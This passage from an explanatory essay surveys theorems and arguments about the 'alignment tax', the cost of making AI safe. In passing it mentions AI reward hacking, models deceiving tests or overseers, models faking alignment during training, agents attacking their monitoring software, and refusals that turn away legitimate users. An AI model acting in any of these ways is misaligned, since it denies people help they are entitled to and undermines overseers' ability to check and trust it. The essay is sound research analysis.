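The definition also averages over the answers that the model gives, while the proof is valid only if we average over the answers that the attacker expects. Suppose an attacker thinks a million answers are equally likely, only the right one is forbidden, and the model states it. This leaks 20 bits by the definition but only 0.00002 bits by the proof's average, which multiplies the 20 bits by the one-in-a-million chance that the attacker assigned to that answer. The exact formula depends on which average we use, but the conflict over shared knowledge doesn't.

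If the researcher and the attacker have the same question and initial beliefs, randomised response can reach the limit. For questions that overlap only partly, Glukhov and colleagues don't give a method that comes close, so the smallest possible loss may be larger than their formula implies.

### Agreeing on what an AI should do

Even without attackers, a developer has to find out what people want. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models this as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI. They have M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. For each objective, every agent has private information and its own initial beliefs about how well a given outcome scores. The agents exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, any two agents' estimates differ by at most ε.

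Nayebi proves that for some objectives and initial beliefs, the agents must exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

With 100 objectives, 10 agents and ε = 0.01, this comes to 100 × 100 × 6.6, or about 66,000 bits, ignoring constants. That is about 8 kilobytes, or three pages of text.

The logarithm appears because it takes about log(1/ε) bits to convey a number between 0 and 1 to within ε. If the agents' private information is unrelated, they can't use fewer bits by guessing the number. The proof then adds up these bits over all objectives and pairs of agents.

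This is a limit on communication and doesn't imply any loss of capability. A system that has been through the whole conversation could be just as good at mathematics as one that hasn't. The required communication is what Leike calls a development tax. If each bit came from a person choosing the better of two answers, the example would require 66,000 choices, which a large company could easily afford.

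Not all of that communication is a tax, either, because a developer who doesn't care about safety still has to convey what the system is supposed to do. If one of five objectives is helpfulness and the other four concern safety, then under the formula four fifths of the communication is due to safety.

Alignment becomes impractical only with an enormous number of objectives. If people had a separate value for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts about the world, there would be 2^100 objectives, or about 10^30. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a short list. That is sensible, but human values probably have more structure than this worst case. A single rule against lying, for example, covers a vast number of situations, so people don't have to negotiate each one.

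The N² is also open to question. The proof, which Nayebi (2025) set out in an earlier version of the work, counts communication separately for each pair of agents. But the agents in this model broadcast their messages, so a single message from each agent could inform all the others. In that case, the minimum communication for the proof's example would grow with N instead of N², and 10 agents would need about 6,600 bits.

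Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement. Leaving out constants, it needs

M N² D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²) messages,

where D is the number of possible states of the world for each objective. For a restricted class of conversations, Nayebi proves a stronger lower bound that also grows with D, and describes the two as closely matched. They do grow with D at a similar rate, but the algorithm's second term can be huge. In our example, with δ = 0.01 and 1,000 states, that term is 10^21, while the stronger lower bound is at most about 10 million. The algorithm proves that agreement is possible, but it is a poor guide to the least communication required.

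Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people intended, is "globally inevitable" when there are many possible states. The main theorem behind this concerns agents that learn about one another's beliefs by random sampling. To detect a sufficiently rare difference, they may need on the order of e^D samples for D states, or about 5 × 10^21 for only 50 states. This limit doesn't apply to a developer who deliberately searches for dangerous cases, which Nayebi recommends.

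The biggest problem with using these results to measure a safety tax is that agreement isn't the same as safety. A group can agree on a harmful plan, and a system that follows a few firm rules may do no harm even if it has never reached agreement with anyone on most things.

### Teaching an aligned model a new task

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, deal with capability directly. They consider a company that takes an aligned model and trains it further on a task of its own, such as programming. This can make the model less safe even if the new data contains nothing harmful. To prevent that, the company adds safety examples and trains the model to minimise

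error on the task + λ × error on the safety examples.

A larger λ puts more weight on safety. Chen and colleagues define the capability loss as the model's extra error on the task, compared with a model that has learned the task perfectly. They prove that

capability loss ≤ λ × (sum of share × disagreement).

The sum includes only prompts that could appear in both the task data and the safety data. For each prompt, "share" is how often it appears in the safety data, and "disagreement" is how much the desired answers in the two datasets differ.

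Suppose λ is 0.5, 10% of the safety prompts also belong to the task, and the disagreement on each of these is 2. The capability loss is then at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. A loss of 0.1 in these units means that the model typically gives the desired answer about 10% less probability than a perfect model would.

This is an upper bound on the loss, so it can't show that any loss is unavoidable. Despite the paper's title, the theorem gives a condition for avoiding a trade-off. If no prompts overlap, the maximum loss is zero, so the company loses nothing by adding the safety data.

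To prove it, Chen and colleagues imagine a model that gives the task's answers to every task prompt and the safe answers to all other prompts. Training finds the model with the lowest combined error, so the trained model's combined error can't be higher than the imaginary model's. The imaginary model is perfect at the task and gives wrong safety answers only to prompts that overlap. The trained model can therefore lose no more on the task than λ times the error from that overlap.

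This assumes that some setting of the weights would produce the imaginary model and that training finds the best setting. In practice, safety training can disturb unrelated abilities. This happened in Sun and colleagues' Qwen model even with general examples mixed in.

Where prompts do overlap, the conflict is real, because one model can't both answer a request and refuse it. But the formula can greatly overstate the loss. Suppose that for one prompt the safety data always has a refusal, the task data has one only one time in a million, and both datasets count equally. The model with the lowest combined error refuses about half the time, which gives a capability loss of 0.69 on that prompt. The formula gives a maximum of 13.8, 20 times as high.

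The company could instead keep the model's weights within a distance r of the aligned model's weights. For this method, Chen and colleagues prove a maximum loss of safety, which is proportional to r, and a minimum gain on the task. Their formula for the minimum gain doesn't contain r, so it can't hold when r is very small, because a model that can't change gains nothing. The proof works only when r is large enough for the model to take a full step towards the task.

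Their experiments used Llama 2 7B. As the formula predicts, the model's performance fell least on a programming task, whose prompts had little in common with the alignment data. But that data was Orca, a general collection of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The experiments therefore tested whether a model could learn one set of answers without forgetting another, and they reveal little about refusing harmful requests.

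*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports a more direct test of SafeLoRA, a method that restricts how fine-tuning can change an aligned model. In two Llama models, SafeLoRA improved safety but reduced accuracy on all four tasks. But when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned to answer science questions, SafeLoRA made it both less safe and less accurate, so the method can't be on the trade-off frontier in that case.

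### Never being wrong

The most sweeping claim comes from Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once, using strict definitions of the three terms:

- A safe system never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- A trusted system is one that people assume to be safe.
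- An AGI has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system called A predicts whether computer programs eventually stop. We write a program, G, that runs A on G's own code. If A predicts that G will stop, G runs forever. If A gives any other output, G stops at once.

A safe system can't answer that G will stop, because giving that answer would make it false. So G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this by the same reasoning. A human can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so A isn't an AGI.

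The argument adapts proofs that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Retraining A to recognise G doesn't help, because we can write a new program that runs the retrained system on the program's own code. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through a network. In the network problem, the system may take longer instead of failing. For a suitable network with a billion points, a safe and trusted system needs nearly a billion steps to rule out a route that a human can rule out with a short proof.

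The conflict remains under a weaker definition of safety, which requires that if a system answers "stops" with probability p, the program must actually stop with a probability within 0.25 of p. For any system that meets this definition and always finishes its own calculations, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time but on which the system never gives an answer.

Even the weaker rule has to hold for every program. If a developer accepts one wrong answer per million questions in ordinary use, the system can answer every question and be wrong about G. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule out looser definitions like this, which may be good enough for many purposes.

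Relaxing trust changes which problems count as solved by a human. The human's proof that G stops assumes that A is safe. Without that assumption, the human can't give this proof, and G no longer counts as solved. The same software could therefore qualify as an AGI while people doubt it and stop qualifying once they trust it, even though its abilities haven't changed.

A more basic reason the theorem doesn't establish an alignment tax is that an unsafe system does no better on G, at least if it always gives the same answer to the same question. Whether it answers that G will stop or that G will run forever, G does the opposite.

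People have the same limitation. If Ann never asserts anything false, then the sentence "Ann will never assert this sentence" is true, and everyone except Ann can say so. We wouldn't conclude that her honesty has made her less intelligent.

Panigrahy and Sharan reply that safe and trusted systems could still solve a vast number of problems, but that it is worth knowing about barriers no such system can overcome. They also suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems may encounter questions about themselves in practice. Both points are reasonable, but neither is an estimate of how much useful work a safe system would fail to do.

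They have since retitled the paper *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. "Accurate" is a better word than "safe" for a system that makes no false claims, because such a system could still help someone commit a poisoning.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses related logic to argue that no algorithm can certify that a general system will stay safe forever as it modifies itself. If that is right, people may be unable to prove that such a system is safe, but a safe system needn't be less capable.

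### Comparison with the privacy bounds

Only one of the four theorems, by Glukhov and colleagues, combines an exact safety rule with a limit on how useful a wide range of systems can be.

| Result | Is safety defined? | Is usefulness defined? | Does it cover every system? | Does a known method come close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy bounds | Yes | Yes, as error or data required | Yes | Yes, for many tasks |
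| Glukhov and colleagues | Yes, given a list of forbidden answers and attackers' beliefs | Yes, as information learned | Only systems that treat all users alike | Only when user and attacker want the same thing |
| Nayebi | Only as agreement | No, it counts bits exchanged | Yes, for the hardest objectives | No, the gap is enormous |
| Chen and colleagues | Only as matching example answers | Yes, as error on a task | No, only ideal versions of two training methods | Not applicable, since it gives a maximum loss |
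| Panigrahy and Sharan | Only as never making a false claim | Only as solving every problem humans provably can | Yes | Not applicable, since it mostly gives no amount |

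## Is a trade-off inevitable, or can alignment make systems more capable?

No theorem shows that every aligned system must be less capable, so people on both sides of the question rely on informal arguments. Surveys of the same research disagree. Wang and colleagues define the safety tax as a loss that training on safety data will "inevitably" cause, so their definition assumes that the trade-off is unavoidable. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume an unavoidable loss.

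### Settings that trade safety for speed

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the owners of any advanced AI will be able to trade safety against capability. They can test a system less before release, or let it act without waiting for a person to understand and approve its plans. They can also give it money, extra computers and full internet access, or hold it less strictly to laws and customs. Each of these choices lets the system do more but raises the risk of a serious accident.

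Byrnes accepts that some testing makes a product better, because it reveals faults the developer wants to fix anyway. But some amount of testing is best for capability, and any testing beyond that reduces capability.

Examples don't prove that every safe design involves such a choice. We also have to rule out cases in which nobody would want more testing, and there seem to be two. The system might be good enough at deception to pass every test, which would make testing useless, but then the developer faces a harder choice about whether to release it at all. Everyone might also be certain that the system is already safe, which is unlikely for anything new.

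The argument is fairly convincing, but it shows only that the tax is above zero. Suppose a system is most useful after 10 days of testing, and extra days reduce its value by 0.1% times the square of their number. One extra day then reduces its value by 0.1%, three by 0.9% and ten by 10%. These numbers are invented, but any smooth curve is nearly flat at its top, so a small amount of extra safety should reduce a system's value very little.

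Byrnes doesn't claim that the tax is large. He would reject a safety proposal only if the safe AI could never achieve some things, no matter how much extra time and money it had, and was also too limited to help with research on making superhuman AI safe. Otherwise he wants the tax to be as low as possible, because ambitious, competitive or desperate people will be tempted to skip the safety measures.

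One reader objected that the size of the tax is secondary, because governments need safety measures they can check and enforce, and companies will complain about any rule. Byrnes agreed that outsiders should be able to audit the setting, but replied that more people will evade an 80% tax than a 0.1% tax, however good the enforcement. Both points seem right. A measure with a low tax that nobody can verify may achieve less than one with a higher tax that inspectors can check.

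Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* restates the trade-off in terms close to Christiano's choice between reducing the tax and paying it. Better techniques give more safety for the same loss of usefulness, while a bigger "safety budget" increases the loss that a developer will accept. This assumes that developers choose the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff may instead choose whatever measures satisfy them. Its spending is then a poor guide to how much safety has to cost, because some of the money went to measures that only make the company look safe.

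### Alignment that companies want anyway

Cameron Berg and co-authors argue in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) that some alignment techniques make systems more capable. Their main example is training on human feedback, which makes models less toxic and dangerous. It also makes them so much more useful that all the leading AI companies have adopted it, probably to compete rather than to prevent catastrophe. GPT-4, for instance, is more useful and more aligned than the pretrained model it came from.

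Berg and colleagues claim that a good technique can "shift the entire tradeoff curve", not that it removes trade-offs, so they and Byrnes can both be right. Suppose the best existing method produces a system that scores 50 for safety and 60 for usefulness, and a new method produces one that scores 80 for both. Everybody should prefer the new method. But if it can also produce a system that scores 70 for safety and 84 for usefulness, its owner still has a reason to give up some safety.

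One reader of the post objected that training on human feedback usually teaches a model to be helpful and harmless at the same time. If the people giving feedback had rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably have been at least as capable and would have refused less. The gain from training for helpfulness can therefore hide a loss from training for harmlessness, which fits Yoon and colleagues' English results with matched models. Berg and colleagues correctly reply that the training changes far more than refusals, but that doesn't rule out a loss from the harmlessness part.

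Another reader argued that a company will compare alignment with other uses of the same money. If spending $1 million on alignment raises a model's score by two points, and spending it directly on capability would raise the score by three, the model scores one point lower than it could have. Berg and colleagues answer that alignment may sometimes be the cheapest way to improve a particular capability. This is possible, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish it.

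A third objection is that useful alignment research may also help unsafe systems. Suppose it cuts the time needed to build a dangerous AI from five years to four, and a safe one from eight years to six. The research has made AI more capable and narrowed the gap, but the safe system still arrives two years after the dangerous one. Alignment research could therefore make today's products more capable while safety still carries a tax in the systems that matter most.

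### Does following instructions count as safety?

A model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so making it follow them counts as progress on both. Whether it also counts as progress on safety depends on what we are worried about. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three aims that researchers call alignment: ensuring that a system reliably does its tasks, that it doesn't worsen harmful trends in society, and that it doesn't try to take control from people.

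Progress on one aim can set back another. If a model invents fewer facts, it does its tasks better and spreads less misinformation, but a better-informed model might be better at deceiving the people who oversee it. Jha and colleagues propose this trade-off as a hypothesis to test and have not measured how often it happens. They accept that some methods, such as filtering the training data, can serve several aims at once.

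*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), a related post from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, raises the same question. It lists ten techniques as evidence that alignment improves performance. Most make answers more accurate or helpful. One trains a model to find mistakes in other models' answers, another gives feedback on each step of a mathematics problem, and a third repeatedly combines and refines a model's plans. These improvements are useful, but none of the three would stop a model from helping a competent criminal. Another of the ten, Lin and colleagues' weight averaging, recovers part of the lost performance, so the tax is smaller but still positive.

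*Safetywashing* (2024) warns that scores on many safety tests correlate closely with general capability, so a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Researchers can guard against this by reporting each test's correlation with capability. A technique is better evidence for Berg's view if it raises safety scores by more than its effect on capability would predict than if it simply raises both.

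The "clean energy" comparison has a similar weakness. Solar panels cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30, so some places have switched to renewable power just to save money. But solar power runs a fridge as well as coal power does, so the buyer gives up nothing. A safeguard that refuses requests is more like a filter on a coal plant's chimney. Research can make the filter much cheaper, but the plant would still be slightly cheaper to run without it. The post concedes that not every technique will have a negative tax, and that its examples are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

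Companies may also favour techniques that all fail in the same circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compared seven alignment techniques. Three were cheap enough for companies to adopt readily: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These three shared five weaknesses, including that they could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if checking its work was as hard as doing it.

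This matters because developers hope that one safeguard will work when another fails. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

Dung and Mai think that an AI built to explain and predict without pursuing goals would avoid most of the shared weaknesses. But it would probably be much less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies have little reason to build it. These are judgements, not experimental results, but they give us a reason to doubt that companies will make AI safe enough by adopting only profitable safety measures.

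### A tax that changes with capability

Most measurements of the alignment tax describe one model at one time. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) instead asks how the tax might change as a technology becomes more powerful. The tax here is the total developers need to have spent on safety, divided by the total they have spent on capability. The table gives an invented example.

| Spent on capability so far | Spending on safety needed by then | Tax |
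|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 10% |
| $10 trillion | $500 billion | 5% |

A developer that always spends 10% as much on safety as on capability has enough at four of these five points. But at $100 billion of capability spending, it has spent only $10 billion on safety, which is $40 billion too little. It could not have learned this from its experience up to $10 billion. It needed to spend $49 billion on safety as capability spending rose from $10 billion to $100 billion, but it needs only another $50 billion for the next $900 billion of capability spending.

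Cotton-Barratt expects a peak of this kind for most dangerous technologies. A weak technology needs few precautions, and a mature one needs only the continued use of methods that researchers have already worked out. In between, the tax also includes the research needed to develop those methods. The long-run tax can be small without reaching zero. Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of sending data over unreliable lines, but they still take up a little of every transmission. If researchers finish the safety work early enough, the tax might never rise above its long-run level.

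The height of the peak probably matters most. Companies and governments could easily agree to a tax that never exceeded 0.1%, but a peak at which safety cost 1,000 times as much as capability would require extraordinary coordination. A sudden peak is harder to handle than a gradual one. Developers could prepare by spending more in advance, but some safety research may be impossible until more powerful systems exist.

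In a follow-up post on AI, Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak will come when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. AI systems only about as clever as people would find it hard to build independent power. By the time AI is vastly more capable, it will probably have helped researchers work out how to make such systems safe. The worst period is in between, when AI might automate capability research before safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure.

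Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident about this, and the order of automation could be the other way round. The tax might also rise sooner. A reader of Redwood Research's post argued that a company's own AI agents could attack the software that monitors them even if they were only moderately good at hacking. The curve also depends on how much risk people will accept, much as the accuracy lost to differential privacy depends on ε. A stricter limit on risk raises the curve, and for AI nobody knows by how much. We therefore can't use the model to work out the size of the tax, but it does show why a low tax today is weak evidence of a low tax later.

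### Three kinds of constraint

Whether a safety measure has to reduce capability depends on what it requires of the system. Some measures make the system do what the user already wants, some make it withhold something the user wants, and some use resources for checking.

Users often want honesty. Suppose an accountant asks a model to add up 200 invoices, two of which are illegible. An honest model gives the total for 198 and lists the two it couldn't read, while a less honest one invents plausible amounts. Here a safety property makes the system more useful to the accountant. Teaching honesty costs money, but even a developer who cared only about sales would have a reason to pay for it. The same is true of Berg's best examples, and of the protection against overfitting that differential privacy gives an analyst.

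Refusals withhold something the user wants. Suppose 100 people send a model identical requests for help breaking into an encrypted drive. Ninety-five have forgotten their own passwords and five have stolen the drive. If the model sees only the text and answers with probability p, it helps 95p owners and 5p thieves on average. To turn away four of the five thieves, it can answer only 20% of the time, which also turns away 76 owners.

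Differential privacy causes a similar loss, because noise that hides Ann's record from an attacker also hides it from an honest researcher. In both cases the loss comes from the rule itself, so a better algorithm can't remove it. The developer could avoid some of the loss in the encrypted drive case by verifying owners, as Anthropic does with biomedical researchers.

A reader of Berg's post made the more general point that an agent required to serve goal B as well as goal A will achieve less of A. Berg and colleagues reply that developers should make B one of the agent's own goals. That might remove its motive to resist, but working on B would still take time away from A. The agent avoids this loss only if serving B also helps with A, as honesty helps the accountant.

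Checking always uses some time or computing power. Catching faults that the user cares about can make this worthwhile, but only up to a point, as Byrnes says of testing. The remaining overhead may be small if developers check selectively. Ozzie Gooen suggests in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (2026) reserving very expensive precautions for the few actions that might cause a catastrophe. If 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much as usual, the total cost rises by 0.001 × 99, or 9.9%.

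This works only if the danger is concentrated in a few actions that the developer can identify. If 5% of actions need the same treatment, the tax is 495%. Sorting the actions also adds to the tax, and if the sorting misses a fifth of the dangerous ones, those get no extra protection, however good the checks are. Gooen suggests designing the work so that it needs less sorting. Companies already do this with money. They let a few trusted employees use the bank account, and everyone else has to send those employees a request.
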